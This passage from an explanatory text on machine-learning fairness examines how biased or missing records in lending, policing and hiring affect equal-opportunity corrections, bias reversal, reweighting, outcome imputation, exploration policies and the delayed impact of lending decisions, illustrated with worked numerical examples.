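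Errors that favour the other group do more damage. Suppose the lender recorded half of A's 100 bad loans as repaid, again at every score. At a threshold of 0.75, A's files show 295 acceptances among 350 supposedly qualified people, or 84%, when the true rate is 90%. The recorded rate falls because it is a weighted average of A's true positive rate and its lower false positive rate. If the lender also sets B's rate to 84%, the acceptance rate for qualified people in B will be 6 percentage points below that for qualified people in A. Liao and Naghizadeh find that equal opportunity generally fails under such errors, though the damage was slight in a German credit data set, where few people in the favoured group (those over 30) were unqualified.

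### How likely is bias that ignores people's features?

Many real errors don't fall evenly on all qualified members of a group, although assuming they do simplifies the mathematics. For example, a lender that is quicker to report late payers from B as defaulters mislabels only people who paid late, and they probably had lower scores than those who always paid on time. This has the same effect on the recorded true positive rate as leaving those people out of the files. In the example with groups a and b, the correction would have opened the same gap if the 30 low scorers missing from b's files had instead been recorded as defaulters.

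Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a hiring model on performance reviews. The reviews can be systematically too negative for some groups and less informative about how well their members work. A model can then pass a fairness test because the test relies on the same biased reviews. They found that 69% of the 14 data sets they examined use a proxy for the outcome of interest. They also show that the false negative rate can be calculated exactly if recording errors are unrelated to features, but warn that making such an assumption when it is unrealistic creates a false sense of security.

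A lender can partly test whether mislabelling affected all of B's good loans at the same rate. If a third of them appear as defaults whatever the applicant's features, no type of applicant from B can have a recorded repayment rate above 67%, so a type with a rate of 95% would rule out this explanation. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) derive a related test for groups that are truly qualified at equal rates. They also show that many patterns of past bias can produce the same data, so a lender cannot work out from the records alone how much bias to undo.

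Real defaults can also result from unequal treatment. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that approves loans by a fair rule but sets interest rates with an older model. If the older model charges one group higher rates, more people in that group default. The files accurately record how people repaid on worse terms, but an equal opportunity correction makes no allowance for those terms.

### Recovering the best classifier

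When bias does fall evenly on a group's qualified members, equal opportunity can make a classifier more accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studied a version of the correction that applies during training. It selects the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data from those that satisfy equal opportunity on that data.

Suppose the best possible classifier would accept 900 people from A, of whom 600 are qualified, and 450 people from B, of whom 300 are qualified. Two thirds of B's qualified people are missing from the training data, so only 100 of the 300 remain, alongside 150 unqualified people. Ordinary training will refuse this whole part of B, because refusing it produces 100 errors and accepting it produces 150. Under equal opportunity, a classifier that refuses everyone in B must also refuse all of A's qualified people. Refusing the 900 people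 from A would produce 600 errors instead of 300, and the total would rise from 450 to 700. Training therefore still accepts the people the best classifier would accept from both groups, because A's records are sound and the constraint ties B's treatment to them.

Blum and Stangl's general result, Theorem 4.1, uses five quantities:

- r is B's share of the population.
- η is the probability that the best classifier is wrong about a person, and it is the same for everybody.
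- β₊ is the probability that a qualified member of B stays in the data.
- β₋ is the same probability for an unqualified member of B.
- ν is the probability that a qualified member of B who stays in the data carries the wrong label.

Training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier, given enough data, if:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

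The first inequality holds when, in both groups combined, more of the people the best classifier accepts are labeled "qualified" than "unqualified". If it fails, training produces a classifier that refuses everybody. The second holds when more of the people the best classifier refuses are labeled "unqualified" than "qualified", and if it fails, training produces a classifier that accepts everybody. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold however strong the bias is, as long as some of B's members remain in the training data with their correct labels.

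Other remedies are less robust. Equalized odds works when people are missing but fails when labels are wrong. A perfect classifier accepts the mislabelled members of B, who appear in the data as wrongful acceptances. A has no such errors, so the classifier seems to violate equalized odds. Reweighting gives B's recorded successes more weight until they make up the same proportion as in A. This works against either kind of bias alone but can fail against both together. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and B has 60 qualified and 180 unqualified members. If two thirds of the unqualified are missing and half of the qualified are mislabelled, the data contain 120 members of B, 30 of them labelled qualified. This proportion is still a quarter, the same as in A, so reweighting changes nothing.

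The theorem assumes that, before the bias set in, both groups were qualified equally often and the best classifier satisfied equal opportunity on the true outcomes. Blum and Stangl defend equal qualification rates with the example of crimes that different groups commit about equally often but for which police arrest one group far more. The invented lender does not meet the equal-rates condition, since 75% of group A is qualified but only 60% of group B. Its score also has four levels, whereas in Blum and Stangl's model everybody the best classifier accepts is equally likely to be qualified. With more levels, false defaults can move a threshold to the wrong level, as they did when the lender settled on 60% instead of 90%.

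Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax some of these conditions. They prove that under Blum and Stangl's model of bias, a classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data exactly when it does so on the true data, for any population. Finding the best of those classifiers is harder. They extend the recovery result to populations in which some people are harder to classify than others, as long as the probability of error stays below a fixed limit under one half. For any population, they recover the decisions of a classifier that may abstain on uncertain cases. They also cover restricted families of classifiers, if the best one would remain the best after small changes to the data. Each recovery result still requires the recovered classifier to satisfy equal opportunity on the true outcomes, at least where it does not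 abstain.

They also argue that recovery eventually fails if the same kind of bias keeps recurring. Their formula gives a maximum of 14 rounds if B is a quarter of the population, η is 10% and up to 10% of B's unqualified members drop out in each round. This conflicts with Theorem 4.1. Any number of such rounds has the same effect as one round with lower β₊ and β₋ and a higher ν, and the theorem allows recovery at any such values for a group of that size. The practical limit is more likely to be the amount of data, because each round leaves fewer records from B and the theorem assumes unlimited data.

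### Why demographic parity reacts differently

Favier and colleagues show that how well demographic parity copes with bad records depends on the kind of bias, even though demographic parity does not use outcomes. They imagine a fair world in which the groups are qualified equally often, and ask whether a model trained on biased data from that world can recover it. Like Blum and Stangl, they assume that the bias depends only on a person's group and true outcome.

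If some labels are wrong but nobody is missing from the data, a classifier accepts the same share of each group in the data as it would in the fair world. Requiring these shares to be equal therefore moves the model toward fairer decisions. As an example of wrong labels, Favier and colleagues cite an American health care algorithm that used medical costs as a measure of medical need, although hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs.

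If people are missing from the data, the requirement overcorrects. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of B's qualified members are missing from the data. A perfect classifier accepts half of A but only a third of the people on record from B. To reach parity on the data without changing its treatment of A, the lender has to accept a quarter of B's unqualified members too. It then accepts 62.5% of all of B, including the members missing from the data. Favier and colleagues suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal may have involved this kind of bias. The tax administration's fraud model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report people of foreign nationality.

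In their experiments on artificial data, a method that enforces parity during training did best when labels were wrong but poorly when people were missing from the data. Reweighting, which they recommend on theoretical grounds for missing people, did worse than they expected, and they could not fully explain why. Equal opportunity has an advantage over parity because bias that affects qualified people evenly leaves the true positive rate correct, whether it mislabels them or leaves them out of the data.

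### Bias reversal

A loan officer who interviews applicants learns things that never reach the files and uses them to decide, so the refusals are not random. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that prejudice can then have the opposite effect on a model to what most people expect.

Their main example is police searches. X stands for what the police record about a pedestrian, such as age, build and location, and U for what the officer notices but does not record. R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, a search costs c, and a prejudiced officer gets an extra benefit τ from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer searches if:

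P(contraband | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR

The larger τ is, the less suspicion the officer needs to search a Black pedestrian. An analyst then trains a model on the searches to predict contraband from X and R. As τ rises, the model's predicted risk for Black pedestrians with any given record falls or stays the same, while the predictions for white pedestrians do not change (Theorem 1).

The proof is short. Let μ be the true share of Black pedestrians with record x who carry contraband. For each of them, let D be the difference between the officer's estimate, which uses U, and μ. The officer searches those for whom D is at least c − τ − μ, so the rate of contraband among the people searched is:

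μ + E[D | D ≥ c − τ − μ]

Here E[ ] means the average. A higher τ lowers the cut-off, so the officer also searches people with a lower D, which cannot raise the average. The rule for white pedestrians does not include τ. If an officer searches every Black pedestrian, the sample of Black pedestrians is representative and the model's estimate for them is exactly μ. The model still overestimates the risk of white pedestrians, because the officer searched only those who seemed suspicious.

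In hiring and lending, prejudice against a group leads to fewer records from that group. The biased manager in Rambachan and Roth's Corollary 3 hires an applicant only if the applicant's expected productivity is at least c + τR. As τ rises, the Black applicants who are hired are stronger in ways their files do not show, so the model's predictions for Black applicants rise.

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B apply to the lender with identical files. After the interviews, the loan officer correctly judges that in each group 25 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 25 have a 70% chance, 25 have 50% and 25 have 30%. The officer approves applicants from A with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and applicants from B with at least a 70% chance. What a model learns about applicants with this file depends on which outcome it is trained to predict.

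| What the model predicts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment among all applicants (unknown to the lender) | 60% | 60% |
| Repayment among approved applicants | 70% | 80% |
| Whether the officer approved the applicant | 75% | 50% |
| Repayment, with refused applicants counted as defaults | 52.5% | 40% |

A model trained on approved applicants scores B 10 points higher than A, although the groups are identical. If the lender needs a 75% chance of repayment to break even, it will approve everyone from B who has this file and refuse everyone from A who has it.

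The theorem compares more prejudice with less, so it does not show that the resulting model is fair or that the group ends up ahead overall. It also implies that if the earlier officer had favoured B, the model would count against B. The result holds despite random errors in the officer's judgement, provided their distribution meets a certain condition. It may not hold if the model cannot use group membership and the other features do not reveal it. Approved applicants from both groups then shape the same predictions, so more prejudice against a group can make the model treat it better or worse. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, which excludes cases where police plant evidence on Black pedestrians or overlook it on white ones.

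### Models that inherit the bias

The last two rows of the table show how a model can instead pass the old prejudice on. Rambachan and Roth prove that this happens when the model predicts the past decision itself, as hiring software commonly does. As the standard for B becomes stricter, fewer applicants from B are hired, so the model predicts a lower chance of hiring for them. Their Theorem 3 shows that the same happens when the analyst counts every unknown outcome as zero, as some medical applications do. A lender that did this would treat everyone it refused as a defaulter.

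An equal opportunity correction does not repair a model trained on the officer's approvals or one that counts refused applicants as defaulters. In the first case, "qualified" means "approved by the officer", so the correction gives approved applicants an equal chance in both groups and ignores the creditworthy people the officer turned away. In the second, the people recorded as qualified are those who got a loan and repaid it. They are the same people as in files that leave refused applicants out, so the recorded true positive rates and any residual unfairness are also the same. Valdrighi and colleagues instead fill in the unseen outcomes with a model's predictions, so the result depends on how accurate those predictions are for each group.

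A firm may still prefer a model that inherits prejudice. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compared the profits from screening a disadvantaged group with two models. One reverses past bias by predicting qualification from data on accepted applicants, and the other inherits the bias by predicting the past decision. The two are equally profitable at only one level of past prejudice. The model that inherits bias is more profitable when prejudice was above that level, and the model that reverses it is more profitable when prejudice was lower.

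If the officer in the example had approved only the applicants from B with a 90% chance of repaying, the model that learns from outcomes would predict a 90% repayment rate for a file with a true rate of 60%. The lender would approve everyone with that file and lose money. This suggests that firms with the most prejudiced records can have a financial reason to use the model that preserves the prejudice.

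### A simulation with police searches

Rambachan and Roth tested their theorems on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They used searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians. The recorded features included age, gender, build, time and place. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the hidden information.

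Rambachan and Roth split the searches at random into two parts. They fitted a model on one part to predict contraband from all the information, including the officer's reasons. They then used this model to decide which searches in the other part an imaginary police force would have carried out, with a separate threshold for each race. The force always carried out half of the searches, but Rambachan and Roth varied the proportion that fell on Black pedestrians from 80% to 95%. Finally, they trained new models on the results, leaving out the officers' reasons.

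As the imaginary police force became more prejudiced, the model trained on search outcomes put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. The model that predicted the search itself and the model that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing both put more of them there. All three results match the theorems.

The simulation shows that the mechanism can work with realistic features and limited data. It is weaker evidence about real police records, because the simulated officers followed the decision rule from the theory. The pedestrians were also all people whom real officers had chosen to search, so any prejudice in those choices remained in the data.

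### Reconciling reversal with residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou show that a group can lose again after harsher screening, while Rambachan and Roth show that it can gain. Both can be right because they study different quantities. Rambachan and Roth study bias reversal, which changes the score that a person with a given file receives. Kallus and Zhou study residual unfairness, which comes from the mix of files among the qualified people on record and can arise even when every score is correct.

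The two papers also make different assumptions. Kallus and Zhou consider it appropriate, for their main examples, to assume that outcomes are missing at random, and under that assumption a stricter standard cannot inflate the score. Rambachan and Roth assume hidden information but add no fairness correction, so their result does not depend on the recorded true positive rate. In the New York data, Kallus and Zhou's model includes the officers' reasons for a stop as recorded features, while Rambachan and Roth hide them.

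A lender may well have both hidden information and a correction, in which case the correction can cancel the reversal. A group's true positive rate depends only on the order of the scores within it. If the reversal raises every score in B by 10 points, a threshold for B that is 10 points higher accepts the same people.

Any gap that remains still follows Kallus and Zhou's formula, but it can favour either group. Suppose A and B each have 100 qualified applicants, 60 with long credit histories and 40 with short ones, and A's files are complete. The lender buys another company's score, which ranks long histories above short ones, and accepts everyone with a long history and no one else, so the true positive rate is 60% in both groups.

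Suppose a strict officer approved half of B's qualified applicants in the past, 45 with long histories and 5 with short ones. B's recorded rate is 90%, and the correction wrongly makes things harder for B or easier for A. But an officer may learn little from interviewing people with long histories and a lot from interviewing people with short ones, who can bring proof of a steady job. An equally strict officer might then have approved 15 qualified people with long histories and 35 with short ones. B's recorded rate would be 30%, and the correction would favour B.

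Neither paper establishes which case is more common or how large the gap will be. The lender cannot find out from its files, because the people it approved are no longer a reliable guide to similar people it refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* offers a more limited test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing algorithm among those with the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. The test uses the same set to judge the algorithm and its alternatives.

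The table lists the main cases, with B as the group that past decisions treated more harshly.

| How the bias entered the data | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of B are missing | Equally likely whatever their features | An equal opportunity correction works |
| Qualified members of B are marked unqualified | Equally likely whatever their features | The correction equalises the true rates, but both groups may face higher thresholds |
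| Either or both of these | Also, the groups are qualified equally often and Blum and Stangl's other conditions hold | Training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier |
| Unqualified members of A are marked qualified | Equally likely whatever their features | The correction generally fails, and B loses if A's false positive rate is below its true positive rate |
| Qualified low scorers are missing or mislabelled more often in B | The distortion is larger in B at the thresholds used | The correction leaves B worse off |
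| B faced a stricter standard, based partly on hidden information | The model learns from approved applicants and uses group membership, with no correction | Bias reversal: the score favours B more as the standard becomes stricter |
| B faced a stricter standard | The model predicts past decisions, or counts unknown outcomes as zero, with no correction | The model inherits the bias |
| B faced a stricter standard, based partly on hidden information | The lender adds an equal opportunity correction | The correction can cancel the reversal, and the remaining gap can favour either group |

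## Correcting for the people missing from the records

A lender that knows its records are selective can try to repair them before applying an equal opportunity correction. The cheapest repair uses only the applications of the people it refused, which it may already have. A second adds a model that estimates how those people would have repaid. The most expensive is to lend to some of them and see whether they repay.

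### Reweighting

Kallus and Zhou propose giving more weight to people on record who resemble those missing from it. When the lender will apply the new rule to every applicant, the weight of a person with features x in group g is:

weight(x, g) = 1 / P(on record | x, g)

The lender then recalculates the true positive rate in each group with these weights:

True positive rate = weight of the qualified people on record whom the new rule accepts / weight of all the qualified people on record

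Their Proposition 6 proves that, with enough data, the reweighted rate equals the rate among all applicants if outcomes are missing at random and the new rule uses only the recorded features and group. The lender can then apply the usual equal opportunity correction to the reweighted rates.

In the earlier example, the lender's records included only 10 of group b's 40 qualified low scorers. Suppose 160 people from group b applied with low scores and the lender approved 40 of them, of whom 10 repaid. Because the lender approved a quarter of these applicants, each of the 10 who repaid is counted four times, which brings the total to 40. The lender approved all 30 qualified high scorers and all 30 qualified middle scorers, so group b's weighted records contain 100 qualified people. The single cut-off accepts 60 of them, the same share as in group a, so the lender doesn't change the cut-off and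 the 18-point gap does not arise.

The lender could calculate the weight from the numbers of applications and approvals, without knowing which of the 120 refused applicants would have repaid. With many features, it can fit a model that predicts the probability of approval and use the reciprocal of that probability as the weight.

An organisation with no files on the people it passed over can weight its records by comparing how common each combination of features is in those records and in a separate sample of the target population. Only the relative weights within a group matter, because a constant that multiplies all of them cancels in the formula. Kallus and Zhou used this approach for the stop-and-frisk estimates, but they had population figures only for race and precinct. They say suitable outside data is rare.

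### Where the weights fail

The table applies the same method to b under different past policies. In every row, b actually has 40 qualified low scorers, and the cut-off actually accepts 60% of b's qualified members.

| What the old lender did with b's low scorers | Qualified low scorers on record | Weight of each | Weighted count | Estimated true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a quarter | 10 | 4 | 40 | 60% |
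| Approved none | 0 | none | 0 | 100% |
| Approved one in 40, and one qualified person got through | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60% |
| The same, but nobody qualified got through | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, but two got through | 2 | 40 | 80 | 43% |
| Approved one in 40, one got through, and the lender caps weights at 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 86% |
| Approved a quarter after interviews that revealed who would repay | 20 | 4 | 80 | 43% |

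If the lender never approved a low scorer from b, it has no such borrowers to count more heavily. It knows from the applications that 160 of these low scorers exist, but not how many would have repaid. The lender would conclude that its cut-off accepts all of b's qualified members and would tighten it.

Very small chances of approval cause almost as much trouble. If each of the 40 qualified low scorers had a one in 40 chance of getting a loan, there would be a 36% probability that none of them was on record. The estimate is right on average but varies widely from one set of files to the next. Capping the weights, as Kallus and Zhou did at 10, makes it steadier but brings back part of the error. With one person on record, the capped estimate is 86%, the same figure that misled the lender in the original example.

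In the last row, hidden information shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. The officer interviewed applicants and picked the better risks, so half of the approved low scorers repay, though only a quarter of all low scorers would. Reweighting treats the approved applicants as typical of all low scorers, so it counts 80 qualified people instead of 40. To raise b's estimated rate to a's 60%, the lender would accept 30% of b's low scorers, which would mean accepting 72% of b's qualified members and 60% of a's. The lender could not tell from its files whether this had happened or whether half of all low scorers really were creditworthy.

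### Filling in the unknown outcomes

Lenders have long tried to infer whether refused applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, developed a method that adds inferred outcomes for selected refused applications to the training data, and concluded that reject inference can improve a score only modestly. Correcting how a lender evaluates its score was more promising. Using the corrected evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. These results concern prediction and profit, and provide little evidence about gaps between groups.

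Valdrighi and colleagues use inferred outcomes to measure and control such gaps. The true positive rate among the people a rule currently accepts is always 100%, so it cannot reveal a gap and a learning algorithm cannot improve it. The people an older rule approved are more informative, since the 86% in the example with a and b was distorted but did change with the new cut-off.

Their alternative is to use the real outcome for everyone accepted and a model's prediction for everyone refused. The resulting rate contains an error that they can write down exactly. For each group:

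Observed true positive rate = actual true positive rate × (1 − rε/q)

- r is the share of the group that the rule refuses.
- ε is the average prediction error among refused people, positive if the model is too optimistic about them.
- q is the share of the group that counts as qualified once the predictions are filled in.

The formula holds because the lender knows how many qualified people it accepted. Errors among refused people change only the denominator, the total number of qualified people.

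In the invented counts from the start, a lender using a threshold of 0.75 accepts 180 of B's 300 qualified applicants and refuses 280 people from B, 120 of whom are qualified. If the model predicts that only 60 of the 280 would repay, B appears to have 240 qualified applicants and a true positive rate of 75%, but the actual rate is 60%. Here rε is −0.12 and q is 0.48, so the factor is 1.25. If the predictions for A were accurate and A's true positive rate were also 60%, the lender would see a false 15-point advantage for B. It would then make things harder for B, repeating the earlier mistake because of the model's underestimates rather than missing files. If rε/q were the same in both groups, both observed rates would be off by the same factor, and equalising them would also equalise the actual rates.

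For equal qualification rates, the observed gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two groups' values of rε. For equal accuracy, it is the true gap minus that difference.

### When a small observed gap guarantees a small real one

Suppose the lender wants the actual gap in true positive rates to be at most ω. Let v be the larger of the two groups' values of rε/q. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough:

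- The observed gap is at most (1 − v)ω/2.
- The groups' values of rε/q differ by at most (1 − v)ω/2.

If the target is 5 points and v is 0.2, each must be at most 2 points. In the example with B, the values of rε/q differ by 25 points, so the guarantee is far from being met.

The lender cannot check the second condition directly, because ε describes people whose outcomes it never sees. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit for ε from everyone that any earlier version of the rule accepted, reweighted to resemble the people the current rule refuses. The limit falls as more people are accepted over time, and rises as the refused people become less similar to them. A lender can meet the condition by predicting better or by refusing fewer people from the group whose outcomes it predicts badly, because a smaller r reduces the effect of prediction errors.

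Imputation therefore has the same main requirements as reweighting. The theory assumes that every type of person the current rule might refuse had some chance of acceptance earlier, and that decisions did not depend on hidden information about the outcome.

Their algorithm, SELLF, tries to meet the conditions while it learns whom to accept. It repeats four steps.

1. Give each applicant a probability of acceptance, and draw the decision at random.
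2. Train the prediction model on the outcomes of accepted people, weighted to resemble all applicants.
3. Fill in the other outcomes, and penalise the decision rule if the observed gap exceeds ω/2.
4. Penalise the rule again if the weights grow large, which happens when it refuses kinds of people that it has seldom accepted.

The last penalty needs tuning. In a test that used equal accuracy as the criterion, the observed gap came to differ from the true gap at low settings. The highest setting removed that difference but made the rule accept too many people, which produced the largest true gap.

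### Results against an algorithm that sees everything

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in a simulated credit market based on American credit scores. Applicants have a score from 1 to 10, which rises by one when they repay a loan and falls by one when they default. A loan is worth making if the chance of repayment exceeds 80%. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps with a target gap of 5 points, then made decisions for 10,000 steps, starting with 1,000 units of money.

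For comparison, they ran PPO, a standard learning algorithm that maximizes only profit, and three algorithms with a fairness constraint (POCAR, ELBERT and FOCOPS) that measured fairness among accepted people. They also ran a version of POCAR that had access to everyone's outcome.

| Algorithm | Outcomes used to measure fairness | Gap in true positive rates (points) | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
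| PPO | None | 38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR | Accepted people's | 37 | 1,627 |
| FOCOPS | Accepted people's | 41 | 1,627 |
| ELBERT | Accepted people's | 30 | 1,630 |
| POCAR with full sight | Everyone's | 5 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | Accepted people's, plus predictions | 3 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, never accepting anyone below a 25% acceptance probability | Accepted people's, plus predictions | 5 | 1,326 |

The constrained algorithms that used data only on accepted people produced results much like those of the algorithm with no fairness constraint. SELLF reduced the gap about as much as the algorithm that had data on everyone. The paper's text gives SELLF's gap as 5 points, but its table gives 3. The version in the last row still met the target, even though it violates the assumption that everyone has some chance of acceptance.

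SELLF also earned more than the algorithm with full sight, which Valdrighi and colleagues attribute to SELLF's higher acceptance rate. The full-sight algorithm learns by a different method, so its results are not an upper limit. In a simulated bail setting that required equal accuracy, it left a gap of 8 points, while SELLF left 5. In a school admission setting that required equal qualification rates, both left a gap of 12 points, well short of the target.

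Fairness reduced profit in the credit simulation. SELLF made 246, about 61% less than PPO's 625. The size of this gap depends on the high bar for a worthwhile loan and on the invented rules for how scores change, so it is a poor guide to how much profit a bank would lose. The practice period is a more general problem. SELLF learned from half a million decisions about simulated people, and Valdrighi and colleagues accept that letting an algorithm learn on real people may be infeasible where the stakes are high. They leave a version that learns from past records to future work.

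### Accepting people in order to learn

If the old policy gave some applicants no chance of acceptance, the only direct way to learn their outcomes is to start accepting some of them. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) argues for this in fair classification by showing how a lender with a fixed cut-off can keep using a poor one indefinitely, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

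Suppose the best cut-off on a credit score is 600, but a lender starts at 700 and everyone it accepts repays. A model trained on those loans makes no mistakes on them. Many learning methods change a rule only in response to mistakes, so the cut-off stays at 700 in every later round. More data does not help, because all of it comes from people above 700. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender that starts out too strict and learns this way will never reach the best rule.

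Some methods extrapolate to people below the cut-off, but they may do so badly. Kilbertus and colleagues drew 10,000 applicants, 80% white and 20% Black, from American credit score data for a bank that breaks even when 70% of loans are repaid. The bank lent to everyone above an initial cut-off, fitted a standard model to the results and used that model from then on. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless to the bank, however many loans it had made.

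Their solution is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. In principle, data from any such policy are enough to find the best rule if they are suitably reweighted. The chance can be small, and acceptance need not be random. For example, a bank could accept every hundredth applicant it would otherwise refuse. For lending, they suggest a policy that accepts everyone the model predicts will be profitable and randomly accepts some of the others. Applicants just below the cut-off have about a one in two chance, and the chance falls towards zero for those further down.

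Random acceptance also corrects for hidden information, which the other repairs cannot do. In the earlier example, the officer's interviews led the lender to count 80 qualified low scorers in b instead of 40. The officer approved 40 low scorers, of whom 20 repaid, and refused 120, of whom another 20 would have repaid. If the lender now approves a random tenth of the 120, it makes 12 loans, and on average 2 are repaid. The lender counts each of those 2 as ten and each of the officer's 20 as one, which gives the correct total of 40. The officer's private impressions cannot distort the random sample, because the officer does not choose it. An estimate from so few loans would be very noisy, so a real lender would need a far larger pool.

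Kilbertus and colleagues used records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to simulate 200 rounds of decisions about whom to release. A fixed cut-off did slightly better than the exploring policies at first. After about 100 rounds, the exploring policies had the higher total benefit, even counting the losses from their early mistakes, and they came closer to demographic parity throughout. Kilbertus and colleagues do not report equal opportunity. They also treat the Florida records as the whole population, although they think selective labels probably affected those records too.

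### Exploration with a real employer's data

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested the idea on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company from 2016 to 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants from their applications alone, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two algorithms, both trained on the outcomes of interviews from 2016 and 2017. The conventional one picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring one adds a bonus for uncertainty:

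Score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × unusualness

Unusualness measures how far an applicant's features are from the average, giving more weight to differences in features that vary little in the training data. An applicant with a rare background can therefore outrank one with a more common background and a slightly better prediction. The algorithms chose as many people as the recruiters had interviewed from January 2018 to April 2019, and updated after every 100 applicants.

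| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring algorithm without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | Slightly under 27% |
| Conventional algorithm with a quota | 19% | About 10% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The conventional algorithm cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring one more than doubled it and still selected far better candidates than the recruiters had. The quota did badly partly because Li and colleagues required it to match the applicant pool within each batch of 100, which usually meant one Black or Hispanic candidate per batch, however strong or weak that batch was. A quota over a longer period might have done better.

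The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms picked. Li and colleagues instead reweighted the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed. They could test whether recruiters spotted talent that the files did not show, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had this ability, the strict ones should have sent stronger candidates to interview, but their candidates were no more likely to be hired. Recruiters also never met the applicants and saw little beyond what the researchers had, so the reweighting is more credible here than it would be for decisions by loan officers or judges.

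The random assignment of recruiters allows a second check. Some applicants got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those whom the exploring algorithm scored highly and 6.3% of the rest. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than its margin of error.

It is less certain that the exploring algorithm gained by learning. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm improved over the 16 months. Their evidence that the exploring one detects changes in applicant quality sooner comes from a simulation in which the quality of Black applicants rose sharply. The algorithm could also learn only from those of its picks whom recruiters had interviewed, whereas in a live trial it would have learned from all of them. The study measures who gets interviews, not whether qualified people in each group have the same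 chance of one. It defines "qualified" applicants as those the company would hire, so any prejudice among interviewers carries over into the data. Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using such algorithms to hire.

### Who pays for exploration

An interview that doesn't lead to a job takes some of the employer's staff time and an afternoon of the candidate's. If the number of interviews is fixed, it also takes a place from another candidate. In the hiring study, the Asian share of interviews fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the exploring algorithm, while the white share barely changed.

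The lender bears the first losses from lottery loans. The 12 made to b's low scorers would lose 1,000 dollars at the earlier figures of 100 dollars earned on a repaid loan and 120 lost on a default. Online lenders often limit such losses by starting new customers with small loans and raising the amount as they repay.

With bail, part of the risk falls on people who have no say in the decision, such as the victims of a released defendant's new crime. Kilbertus and colleagues call it unethical to release defendants by coin flip and leave open how to explore responsibly in criminal justice. The problem is worse for police. To learn about people they normally leave alone, they would have to stop some of them without grounds for suspicion, and most of those stopped would be innocent.

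Exploration can also hurt the people it admits. Ten of the 12 lottery borrowers in b would default. They would have had the money, but the default would be on file the next time they applied for a loan.

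## What one round of decisions does to a group's later standing

A borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit record than an applicant the lender refused. Lending more to a group can therefore lower the group's average credit score, even if the lender has complete records and correct estimates. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) work out when fairness criteria raise or lower a disadvantaged group's scores. They follow the groups through a single round of decisions because a system's designers usually know when they will next review it, and because changes in the economy may matter more than the lender's choices over longer periods.

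### The outcome curve

In the model, people with the same credit score have the same chance p of repaying, whichever group they belong to. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. In their experiment, Liu and colleagues use a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, so the credit score of an accepted person changes on average by:

Expected change = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

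This is zero when p is two thirds. A borrower with a 75% chance of repaying gains 18.75 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 15.

The lender's expected profit has the same form. If the lender earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 400 on a default, its expected profit is 100p − 400(1 − p), and it breaks even when p is 80%. The lender's break-even point therefore usually differs from the borrower's.

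The average change for a whole group is the sum, over all credit scores, of:

share of the group with that score × probability of acceptance × expected change if accepted

The table applies this to the 500 invented applicants from B. At the start, 100 of them had a 90% chance of repaying, 120 had 75%, 180 had 50% and 100 had 30%.

| Lowest chance of repaying that the lender accepts | Share of B accepted | Average change in B's credit scores |
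|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | +10.5 |
| 75% | 44% | +15 |
| 50% | 80% | +1.5 |
| 30% | 100% | −15 |

Plotting the last column against the second gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It rises, then falls, because the lender accepts the least risky borrowers first and each additional borrower has less to gain. B's curve peaks when the lender accepts 44% of the group and falls below zero at about 82%.

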